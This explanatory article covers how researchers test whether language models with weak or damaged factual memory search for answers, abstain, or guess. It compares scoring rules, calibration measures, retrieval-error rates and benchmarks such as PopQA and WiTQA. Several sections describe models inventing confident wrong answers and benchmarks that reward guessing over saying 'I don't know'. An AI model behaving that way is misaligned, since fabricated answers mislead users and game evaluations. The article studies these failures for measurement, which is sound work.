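# Testing Whether a Language Model with Degraded Memory Looks Things Up When It Should and Avoids Confident Errors

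## What memory loss means for a language model and what a test must check

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training stores many facts in the weights, so a model can often name a country's capital or a novel's author without consulting a document. Some models hold few such facts. Their developers may have intended this, or compression or further training may have damaged the stored facts. Such a model can still be useful if it looks up what it lacks and declines to answer when looking it up cannot help. Otherwise it tends to write fluent wrong answers that readers cannot easily spot. Researchers therefore test how these models behave when asked for facts they lack.

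### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Parametric memory is the set of facts a model can produce from its weights, also called parameters, without an outside source. A model can also use text that a user pastes in or a search tool fetches when the model is run. Researchers call a store of such text non-parametric memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) combined the two by giving a trained model a searchable index of Wikipedia. Replacing the index with a newer one updated what the system could answer. Changing a fact in the weights usually takes more training, and it is hard to change only that fact.

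A model also recalls text in its prompt more accurately than text it saw only in training. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training text and compared the text in the prompt to working memory. A model asked about a book will get the contents roughly right, but its answers get much better if the relevant chapter is in the prompt. By Patel's rough figures, one version of Meta's Llama 3 keeps about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) of its training text, against about 320 kilobytes of temporary storage for each token in its prompt. Storage space is not the same as information, so the ratio of 35 million to one overstates the difference, but the model does keep more information about each token in its prompt.

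A closed-book test measures parametric memory by asking a model questions without giving it documents or search. The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which trained models to answer from the question alone and tested whether larger models store more knowledge. A later example is SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI put to its models without browsing. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorts the responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted.

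Closed-book tests can misjudge what a model knows. A model may guess an answer correctly, or it may fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) cites studies in which the use of stored information depended on the task and format of the original training. A careful tester therefore asks each question in several wordings. If a model has lookup built in, the tester also has to disable it first. In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this by blocking the special tokens their model uses to call its database.

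### How memory comes to be small

A memory-degrading model is one whose parametric memory is small by design or shrinks later. There are several routes to that state.

- Training can keep facts out of the weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, gave their model no training signal for factual details that it could fetch from a database.
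- A small model has less room for facts than a large one.
- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights that seem to matter little; both save memory and computation, and both can damage facts.
- Unlearning is deliberate deletion: developers change a model so that it stops producing chosen facts.
- Later training on new material adjusts the same weights and can overwrite older facts.

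In some of these cases, the weights never stored the fact or no longer hold it, which is an encoding failure. In others, the weights still hold the fact but the model cannot produce it when asked, which is a recall failure. The user gets no answer from memory in either case.

Facts take up space in a model's memory because the model can't predict them from anything else it has learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of an organisation's founding year. General knowledge narrows the year to a plausible range, say 1500 to 2025, which leaves about 500 possibilities. The model must store about 9 bits to pick out the right one, because no rule gives the answer. A spelling rule also takes up space, but it helps the model predict the text of every document. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to predict that, at a fixed memory size, storing more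 independent facts makes each of them less reliable. Small models do show this shortage of space. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that closed-book accuracy rose with size across a family of models called nanochat, and that the smaller ones had a larger relative gain when given a passage containing the answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) had found that retrieved text significantly improved smaller models.

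### The "cognitive core" and the objection to it

One reason to want a model that knows little is that it could need less computation. Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, asks why a model looking for the most important email in an inbox should do arithmetic on the weights that store the order of the kings of England. If an email required background knowledge, a short summary from a search would supply it with far less computation. A model without those stored facts might run all day on a phone. Another reason is control. Zhao and colleagues point out that when facts are in a database, people can inspect, correct or delete one without retraining the model.

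Karpathy's reason is more ambitious. He told Patel that a model trained on internet text picks up both knowledge and the procedures that make it intelligent. He thinks the knowledge may hold back the intelligence, because models rely on what they remember and do poorly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He proposed removing much of the knowledge and keeping a "cognitive core" of problem-solving machinery, perhaps with as few as a billion parameters. When asked a factual question, he said, such a model "knows that it doesn't know" and looks up the answer. He would still keep some basic curriculum and remove only the esoteric knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything could not think in its head.

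Goedecke, responding to an earlier tweet by Karpathy, doubts that a model's ability to reason can be separated from its stored knowledge. People learn reasoning techniques from concrete examples and generalise only after much practice. A model may also depend on such examples, so removing them could remove its ability to use the techniques. He adds that reasoning may need broad abstractions, and that those may need many parameters whether or not the model stores trivia.

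Some evidence now favours a partial separation between memory and reasoning. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split the weight matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model into components and ranked them by how sharply the model's average prediction error responds to changes along each one. The components with little effect on average were the most involved in reciting memorised text, so the researchers removed them. The model got worse at recalling facts but could still reason logically and find answers in a supplied text, which is consistent with Karpathy's view. However, it also got worse at arithmetic, which most people would consider a form of reasoning.

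*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters performs about as well as much larger ones, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on competition mathematics and programming. It proposes that reasoning with checkable answers compresses into few parameters, whereas covering open-domain knowledge takes many. The result is evidence against the idea that strong reasoning always takes a large model. It is weaker evidence against the idea that reasoning relies on stored examples, because contest problems include most of the facts needed to solve them and the model may well have kept the mathematical techniques.

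A damaged model may fetch the right passage and still answer wrongly because the damage also impaired its reasoning. A tester who sees only the wrong answer could mistake this for a memory failure.

### What the model can do and what it should do

A model with a search tool can answer a factual question from memory, look the answer up (retrieve) or decline to answer (abstain). The right choice depends on what the model knows and what the available sources contain. Here, "knows" means only that the model would answer correctly in a closed-book test.

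| State of the model | Answers from memory | Retrieves | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Right | Needless retrieval | Needless abstention |
| Does not know, but could find out | Missed retrieval; also a confident error if the wrong answer shows no doubt | Right | Missed retrieval, though with no false answer |
| Does not know and cannot find out | Confident error if the wrong answer shows no doubt | Needless retrieval | Right |

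Zhao and colleagues use the question of when Napoleon was born (15 August 1769) to explain what a model should and should not store. A model that has stored the date should give it. A search would take time and cost money to return the same date, and "I don't know" would withhold a correct answer.

Now suppose that compression has destroyed the date. The user asks the same question, but the model is now in the second row and should search. It has probably kept the knowledge surrounding the date, though. Zhao and colleagues separate common knowledge (a person has a mother, and a birth at some place and time) from specific knowledge (this date, this town). If the common knowledge survives, the model can still write a well-formed eighteenth-century date in the same assured tone as before, and nothing in the sentence will show that the model has lost the real one.

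Without the search tool, the question falls into the third row, where the model should abstain. A question's row therefore depends on both the model's weights and whether it can search.

Scoring with the grid relies on hindsight, which is a little harsh because a model often cannot tell before searching whether a source has the answer. A model that searches once, finds nothing and abstains has acted sensibly, even though the grid counts the search as needless. A model that is 70% confident in an answer may also do well to check it if a mistake would have serious consequences. These decisions depend on the value of retrieval, which is how much one more lookup is expected to improve the outcome, minus the time and compute it takes.

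### Two questions that overall accuracy cannot answer

A model's retrieval trigger is the rule or learned behaviour that decides whether it consults a source. A trigger that worked well before memory loss may be wrong for many questions afterwards. A test must check whether the model looks things up more often on questions where its memory has worsened, and whether it is also less confident about them.

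The word "where" matters in the first question because a model can get every answer right without searching selectively. Say a model is asked 100 questions, each with an answer that a search would find. Before compression, it knows 70 answers and searches for the other 30. Compression destroys 30 of the facts it knew, leaving 40 known and 60 unknown. If the model now searches for exactly those 60, it still gets all 100 right. A model that searches every time also gets all 100 right, before and after compression, but its trigger hasn't responded to the lost facts.

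Counting searches also doesn't show whether a model searches on the right questions. If the compressed model searches on 60 questions chosen at random, on average 36 of those searches will be for facts it lacks and 24 for facts it still holds. It will then miss 24 needed searches and make 24 needless ones, while searching as often as the ideal model.

The tester therefore needs closed-book results for every question from both before and after the loss. These show which answers the model lost and which it kept, so the tester can compare how often it searches in each group. If searching rises equally in both, the model is searching more in general and has not detected its gaps.

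In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained a model on text in which placeholders replaced most names. Its closed-book accuracy on one question set was 1.1%, against 24.7% for an otherwise identical model trained on ordinary text. On a different question set, with a search tool available, it searched on 56% of questions and the ordinary model on 41%. If its memory held as few of the answers to the second set as to the first, it should have searched almost every time, but it did not search on 44% of the questions. Because this compares averages on different question sets, it cannot show on which questions the model should have searched but didn't.

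The second question concerns the answers a model gives without searching. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports SimpleQA results for two models with similar accuracy but very different error rates. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. When they answered, o4-mini was right about 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%. Neither model is a damaged copy of the other, but a single model that loses facts can also respond in either way, and its accuracy falls by the same amount whether it replaces the lost answers with inventions or with "I don't know".

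Scoring by accuracy favours made-up answers over abstaining. OpenAI notes that a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while a model that abstains has none.

Sources disagree about whether a model with little memory can recognise its gaps. OpenAI argues that this may be easier for a small model than a large one, because a model that knows no Māori can say so, while one that knows some has to work out how confident to be. *Evolve* (2026), which describes a system built around a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters, takes the opposite view, that small models judge the limits of their knowledge unreliably. For that reason it rejects a design in which the model tries its own memory first and consults the store only when that seems insufficient. Its system instead fetches text for every factual query.

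The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's example is about a model that knows nothing of a subject. Compression and later training are more likely to leave a model knowing some facts about Napoleon but not others, which is much closer to knowing some Māori.

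## How to score decisions to answer, retrieve or abstain

A model with a 60% chance of getting Napoleon's birth date right can answer, search or abstain. The best choice depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how much a search would help. A tester can quantify both by assigning points to each outcome. The right decision is the one with the highest expected score, and any other decision loses the difference between its expected score and the highest one.

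### When each choice pays

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose k points and an abstention earn 0. If the model has a probability p of being right from memory, answering gains 1 point with probability p and loses k points with probability 1 − p. The expected score is:

p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p). This is above zero, making answering better than abstaining, when p exceeds k/(1 + k). With a 1-point penalty, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a 4-point penalty, p has to exceed 0.8. With no penalty, the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

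Penalties for errors are much older than language models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. The 2026 paper is the peer-reviewed version of OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*.

A search tool adds another option. Suppose the model loses c points for each search, whether or not it helps, and then answers correctly with probability r. Retrieval has an expected score of (1 + k)r − k − c. With k = 1, r = 0.85 and c = 0.1, that comes to 1.7 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.6. Answering from memory has an expected score of 2p − 1, which is more than 0.6 only if p exceeds 0.8.

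In general, answering from memory scores higher than retrieving when p exceeds r − c/(1 + k). In the example, a model with p = 0.7 would average 0.4 points by answering from memory and 0 by abstaining, but it would score higher still by searching. A model that searches only when it would otherwise abstain therefore searches too little. Even when memory is poor, searching is a mistake if r is below (k + c)/(1 + k), which is 0.55 here, because abstaining immediately would score higher.

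These formulas assume that the model always answers after a search. A model can score higher if it recognises a failed search and abstains. Suppose the 15% of searches that fail all return nothing useful, and the model abstains each time. Retrieval is then worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 points, and the model should use its memory only when p exceeds 0.875. A tester therefore has to record both whether the model searches and what it does afterwards.

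Real models have to act on an estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on a group of questions but gets only half of them right. It doesn't search, because answering appears to be worth 0.8 points, but its actual expected score is 0, and retrieval would have earned 0.6. The opposite mistake loses fewer points in this example. A model that assigns 50% confidence but would be right 90% of the time will search and earn 0.6 instead of 0.8.

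A model can make the first of these mistakes while acting consistently with its stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the same payoffs for answering and abstaining, and calculates a model's regret, the expected score it gives up by choosing the worse option. When the model does choose the worse option, its regret is (1 + k) times the distance between its stated confidence and the threshold. Because the calculation takes the stated confidence as given, the overconfident model above has no regret. Regret measures only whether a model's decisions follow from its stated confidence, so a tester needs the correct answers to check whether that confidence was justified.

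Scoring every abstention at 0 also assumes that the user loses nothing when the model abstains. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes a model for refusing a question it had enough information to answer, since the user must then get help elsewhere. If the benchmark deducts C points for such a refusal, the model should answer when p is at least (k − C)/(1 + k). With a penalty of 4 points for an error and 2 for a refusal, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A similar penalty would suit a model that abstains when a search would have found the answer.

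### What changes when memory gets worse

The threshold for using memory, r − c/(1 + k), does not depend on p, so when a model loses facts, the threshold stays the same and more questions fall below it.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right from memory on 70 out of 100 questions and a 10% chance on the other 30. With the payoffs above, it should answer the 70 from memory, for an expected 0.9 points each, and search on the 30, for 0.6 points each, which gives an expected total of 81. Compression then moves 30 questions from the first group into the second. If the model searches on all 60 questions it now tends to get wrong, its expected total is 72. If it searches only on the original 30, it answers the 30 newly lost questions from memory at an average of −0.8 points each, and its expected total is 30. Of the 51 points lost in that case, 9 are due to the lost facts and 42 are due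 to the model not searching for them.

The threshold drops if r also falls. Compression may damage the model's ability to write a good search query or to use the text that comes back. If r drops from 0.85 to 0.65, retrieval is worth 0.2 points and the threshold drops to 0.6. The model should then answer a question with p = 0.7 from memory, whereas before it should have searched. A tester who kept the old threshold would count that answer as a missed retrieval, although the model made the better choice. If r falls below 0.55, the model should stop searching, and answer when p is above 0.5 and abstain otherwise.

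The tester therefore has to measure r again after the loss, by letting the damaged model search on every question. The cost c can also change, for instance if the damaged model needs several searches to find what it used to find in one. One way to track this is tokens per correctness, the number of tokens a system uses for each correct answer.

### Measuring the model's confidence

A tester can measure a model's confidence by asking the model to state it, by reading the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Lei and colleagues ranked models' responses by confidence to see whether the most useful ones came first. In all five models, stated confidence ranked responses better than the bare decision to answer or refuse. In two models of about 4 billion parameters, token probabilities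 also improved the ranking, but agreement among five samples made almost no difference or made it worse.

Several measures compare these confidence figures with the correct answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0.7 to 0.8, and checks each bin's accuracy against its average confidence:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

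The Brier score skips the bins. It takes each answer's confidence, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result and averages over all answers:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is equal to the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

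AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(tie)

A score of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

For a model that can abstain, two further measures describe what it chose to answer:

Coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

Committed accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions answered

Suppose a model answers every question with a confidence of 0.8, both before and after it loses some facts. It gets 80% of the questions right before the loss and 40% right afterwards.

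| Measure | At 80% accuracy | At 40% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Committed accuracy | 80% | 40% |

Calibration error rises after the loss, because the stated 0.8 is now 0.4 too high. However, its perfect score of zero before the loss is misleading. Suppose half the test was history, which the model got entirely right, and half was geography, which it got 60% right. Its confidence was too low on history and too high on geography, and the two errors cancelled out because they fell in the same bin. With a threshold of 0.8, the model should have searched on every geography question, but it stated the same confidence for both subjects.

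Kalai and colleagues also use two extreme cases to show that calibration error is a poor measure of made-up answers. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible error if they are all correct. In the first case, the user gets only false answers, each with a warning that the user may ignore.

The Brier score is useful as a training target because a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers and reports better accuracy and calibration. The score is harder to interpret as a test result because it depends on accuracy as well as on how good the confidence estimates are. If a model gets 10% of its answers right and always states 10%, its Brier score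 is 0.09. That is better than the 0.16 in the table, though the model gets far fewer answers right and is no better at telling which ones are wrong. An improved Brier score after memory loss may therefore mean only that the questions have become uniformly hard.

AUROC detects the constant confidence in the example, but it is unaffected by the overall level of confidence. Suppose a model states 0.99 on every right answer and 0.95 on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.8 it would still never search. A developer can fix this by raising the threshold to 0.97, but no threshold can fix a model that states 0.8 on everything. A tester can use AUROC and calibration error together to find out which of these problems a damaged model has.

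Coverage and committed accuracy also need each other. A model could reach 100% committed accuracy by answering one easy question and refusing the rest, or 100% coverage by guessing. If the model does not search, the two determine its average score per question:

Score = coverage × ((1 + k) × committed accuracy − k)

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is also worth comparing a system with a policy of never answering. The researchers trained a separate component to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to accept. Compared with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence, the component raised coverage on the TriviaQA question set from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among accepted answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. It also beat the filter on a second question set, NQ-Open, but scored lower there than never answering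 would have at the penalties the researchers set.

All these measures concern the answers a model gives, and none includes r. Suppose a model has p = 0.3 on two questions, but its documents cover only one of them. Even perfect calibration would not distinguish the two questions, so calibration does not measure the value of retrieval.

### Counting missed and needless searches

A more direct test counts the wrong search decisions. The tester first uses closed-book results and the contents of the sources to divide the questions into those that needed a search and those that did not. Then:

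Missed-retrieval rate = questions that needed a search but got none ÷ all questions that needed one

Needless-retrieval rate = questions that got a search without needing one ÷ all questions that did not need one

Neither rate is much use alone, because a model that always searches has a missed-retrieval rate of 0 and a model that never searches has a needless-retrieval rate of 0. Training a model to avoid only one of the two errors can also make one rate low while the other stays high. *HiPRAG* (2025) rewards models during training for good search decisions at individual steps. When it trained a 3-billion-parameter model to avoid only needless searches, the needless rate averaged 4.9% over seven question sets, but the missed rate was 52.7%. When it trained the same model to avoid only missed searches, the needless rate was 6.6% and the missed rate was 16.9%. The small rise in needless searches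 was worthwhile, because accuracy was also higher, at 63.3% against 58.8%.

Researchers often call these errors over-search and under-search, but not all of them calculate the rates the same way. *SAAS* (2026) takes the questions that a model can answer from its own memory and counts how many still led to a search, which corresponds to the needless-retrieval rate above. *Search Wisely* (2025) goes back to the point before each search, makes the model answer from its own knowledge, and counts the search as needless if that answer matches the one the model gave after searching. Its rate is the share of all searches that were needless, so it depends heavily on how many questions needed a search.

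The definition of a missed search varies too. *Search Wisely* counts any wrong answer at a step without a search. This includes errors that a search wouldn't fix, such as when a model already has two dates but subtracts them incorrectly. *MetaRAG* (2026) used a stricter check alongside the diagnosis from its own training. A separate judge saw the question, the retrieved text, the model's reasoning and the correct answer, and recorded a miss only if the model should clearly have searched again before answering. It excluded cases where the model had enough evidence but reasoned badly. The judge's rates were lower than those from the training diagnosis. It recorded missed searches at a rate of 30.1% with *MetaRAG*'s training method, compared with 35.6% with an earlier method.

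The looser definition is a serious problem for a damaged model. If compression has impaired the model's arithmetic, its apparent missed-retrieval rate will rise even if its retrieval trigger works as well as before.

### How the mix of questions distorts F1

Testers may want a single figure for the quality of a trigger, and a common choice is F1. It combines precision, the share of searches that were needed, with recall, the share of needed searches that the model made:

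F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 changes with the share of questions that need a search. Suppose a trigger fires on 90% of the questions that need a search and on 20% of those that don't, and a tester tries it on two sets of 1,000 questions. In the first set 400 questions need a search, and in the second 800 do.

| Result | 400 need a search | 800 need a search |
|---|---|---|
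| Needed searches made | 360 | 720 |
| Needed searches missed | 40 | 80 |
| Needless searches | 120 | 40 |
| Missed-retrieval rate | 10% | 10% |
| Needless-retrieval rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of searches that were needless | 25% | 5% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The policy is the same in both columns. F1 rises because the harder set has fewer questions that don't need a search. The share of needless searches, a measure like the one *Search Wisely* uses, falls from 25% to 5% for the same reason.

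Memory loss turns an easy question set into a hard one, so comparing F1 before and after the loss favours the damaged model and can even hide a decline. If the trigger got worse and fired on only 80% of the questions that need a search and on 30% of those that don't, F1 on the 800-question mix would be 0.85, still higher than the original 0.82. A model that searched on every question would have an F1 of 0.57 on the easier set and 0.89 on the harder one.

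F1 does fall if the trigger does not respond to the loss at all. Suppose the model loses the answers to 400 of the 600 questions it knew but still searches on exactly the same questions. It searches on about 80 of the newly lost questions, so it now makes 440 of the 800 needed searches. Its missed-retrieval rate rises from 10% to 45%, and F1 drops to 0.69. The missed-retrieval rate shows the failure more clearly, and when it is used with the needless-retrieval rate, the model does not score better just for having forgotten more. A tester who wants one number can use the average payoff, with k and c stated, and compare it with the best payoff the damaged model could have achieved.

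### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many benchmarks use no penalty (k = 0). They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and co-authors, argues that this scoring is a main reason models keep making up facts.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, but facts such as birthdays and founding years follow no pattern it could learn. OpenAI proves, under simplified assumptions, that the share of such facts a model gets wrong right after pretraining is at least about as large as the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model would be expected to make up at least about 20% of them, even if every document it saw was accurate. The proof applies to models whose output probabilities match the training text in a certain overall sense. Further training could teach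 a model to abstain, so such errors aren't inevitable.

In practice, grading works against that training, because a model that guesses when unsure outscores one that abstains. Developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and models, so they tend to select for guessing. OpenAI examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading instructions could still put an abstention below an answer rated fair despite factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four older benchmarks and points out that, on multiple-choice questions, even a random guess has a better expected score than abstaining.

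Even with a search tool, a model under right-or-wrong grading still does best to guess when a search finds nothing. Such a model might therefore learn to search and, when that fails, to guess from its degraded memory.

### Stating the penalty in the question

OpenAI's remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the instructions. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 version gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which contradicts its formula.) The tester can also give t points for abstaining and none for a mistake, which produces the same incentives.

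Kalai and co-authors want these instructions added to the main benchmarks, because a separate test for made-up answers would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing. They also propose checking whether a model abstains more as the stated threshold rises, which tests how it uses its confidence without asking it to report that confidence as a number.

Kalai and colleagues tested how a stated penalty for errors would affect the scores of a simple error-reducing method, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. They tried the method with four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Under ordinary grading, it lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5, so a developer looking at that score would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also raised the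 other three models' scores.

Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself. When the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models, the two-answer method still helped all four, and it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling the model about the penalty also helps, because the model can adjust. Without the two-answer method, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when told of the penalty and 0.05 when not.

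The adjustment is clearer with OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, compared earlier. In a new run by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the original questions and got 16.0% right, compared with 20.6% for o4-mini. When the instructions stated that mistakes carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Ordinary accuracy had made the more cautious model appear to know less. A model with damaged memory could also appear to know less than it does if it became more cautious after the damage, which is a good reason to measure its closed-book knowledge with an instruction to guess.

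But instructions don't guarantee good decisions. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four large models scored below zero without the two-answer method, so they would have done better to abstain every time. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

Companies selling retrieval systems can apply the penalty without rewriting the questions. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) asked three commercial systems 1,000 factual questions, three times each, with k = 4. A model without retrieval got 29% right, abstained on 16% and scored −1.93 per question. The retrieval systems scored between 0.77 and 0.86. Google's was the most accurate, at 96.8%, but OpenAI's, at 94.8%, scored higher overall because it abstained more and made fewer mistakes. The third system, made by the researchers' employer, CustomGPT.ai, had the lowest overall score of the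 three.

For 18 questions whose answers were not in the supplied documents, the researchers counted any answer as an error, even a correct one. That rule suits a product that must answer only from a company's files, but it would be wrong for a test of memory, because a model that is free to use its memory should get credit for a fact it still knows.

### Objections to stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues concede that real users seldom say how bad a mistake would be. A model might follow a stated threshold in a test and guess freely in ordinary use. Testing without a stated threshold is closer to ordinary use, but then the tester has to decide how heavily to penalize mistakes, and the model may lose points for answering as if the penalty were different. A tester can run both versions to see whether the model can adjust to a stated threshold and what it does without one.

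A single penalty also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Lei and colleagues object that a wrong medicine dose is far worse than a wrong answer in algebra practice. They assigned separate penalties to 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse, for instance because the question has a false premise. Three models each answered about 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but they scored 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it refused fewer of the questions it should have refused and scored slightly lower.

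These separate penalties also have problems. Lei and colleagues had language models rank mistakes by how bad they would be. On a sample of 1,500 questions, this ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking from 25 human annotators, so the two broadly agreed but often differed on particular questions. Asking the tested models to consider the risk before answering didn't reliably help either. OpenAI answers this kind of objection by arguing that a stated threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still be fair, because every model is given the rule.

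Scoring every response as correct, wrong or "I don't know" is also crude. A model could say that Napoleon was born around 1770, or give the exact date with a warning that it may be wrong. Both responses are more useful than "I don't know" and less misleading than a confident error, but neither fits these categories. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and present their categories as a deliberate simplification.

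Another objection concerns training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes that changing a benchmark affects which finished models developers prefer, but it changes what a model learns only if developers also train on that benchmark. If training still doesn't reward declining to answer, the model will keep learning to answer.

Using the penalty in training also has risks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Some common methods learn from the differences in score among several responses to the same question. If the model abstains in all of them, every response scores 0 and these methods have nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how error penalties can cause this kind of collapse, and cites earlier reports of an "abstention trap". It describes the method of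 Damani and colleagues as the closest to its own fix. Their reward includes a score for stated confidence, so two wrong answers can receive different rewards.

For a model with a search tool, the proposed instructions would also need to state c, the penalty for searching, as well as k. Without that penalty, the best policy is to search whenever doing so makes a correct answer even slightly more likely, and a test cannot mark a model down for looking up things it already knows.

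## Benchmarks that show whether retrieval was needed

To penalize needless searches, a tester must know when the model did not need to search. The tester cannot determine this from a fixed list of questions, because whether a search is needed depends on the model and its sources as well as on the question.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested a version of GPT-3 on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built for the study. The model answered each question once from memory and once with the top passage from a Wikipedia search.

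| GPT-3 on PopQA | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Searching corrected a wrong answer on 17% of the questions and turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. In the latter cases, the retrieved passage contained the correct answer only 14% of the time. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with GPT-3.5, which correctly answered without searching that George H. W. Bush attended Yale. When the search returned a passage about his presidential library on the Texas A&M University campus, the model changed its answer to Texas A&M.

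In PopQA, 66% of questions needed a search if that means only that the model's memory failed, but 17% did if the search must also produce the right answer. A tester can use either definition but has to say which, because a better search engine would raise the second figure without any change in the model.

### Popularity as a stand-in for need

The simplest way to label whether a question needs retrieval is to guess from the question itself. Models tend to remember facts that many documents mention, so a question about an obscure subject probably needs a search. PopQA uses this idea. Its questions come from 16 templates filled with facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as a film, "director" and the director's name. The dataset also includes the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page, as a measure of how well known the subject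 is.

Popularity, measured by page views, predicted what the models knew, but more strongly for large models. The correlation between popularity and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Popularity is therefore a poor label of whether retrieval was needed for small models, which hold few facts. It also fails for relations whose answers a model can guess. Models often named the right country for an obscure place, probably from the sound of its name, and answered "red" to questions about colour.

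The researchers also built a search trigger from page views. For each relation, they chose the popularity threshold that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of questions, and the system searched only when the subject's page views fell below it. With a keyword search engine, GPT-3 searched on 40% of the questions, while the smallest models searched on almost all of them. The same page-view count could therefore trigger a search for one model but not for another.

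A subject's fame is also a weak indicator of how widely people discuss a particular fact about it. Maekawa and colleagues built WiTQA, a set of 14,837 questions, to separate the two. For each question, they counted how often Wikipedia's article introductions mention the subject and how often they mention it together with the relation in question. Accuracy rose steadily with both counts, but not with page views. Large models could often recall a commonly stated fact about a rare subject. Rarely stated facts about common subjects can be hard to look up as well as to recall. For these, keyword search found a passage with the answer less than 60% of the time, because so many other passages mentioned the same subject.

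WiTQA has two further advantages for work on memory loss. First, it includes many well-known facts, and a tester measuring what a model forgets must start with facts the model can recall. In PopQA, by contrast, 65% of the questions concern a subject and relation that never appeared together in the facts Maekawa and colleagues extracted. Second, every WiTQA question comes with a passage that supports the answer, so the tester can check whether the model can read. A model with only 60 million parameters scored 78.1% when given those passages. Some of its errors came from picking the wrong name in the right text. For example, when asked for Charles Wesley's mother, it named his grandmother.

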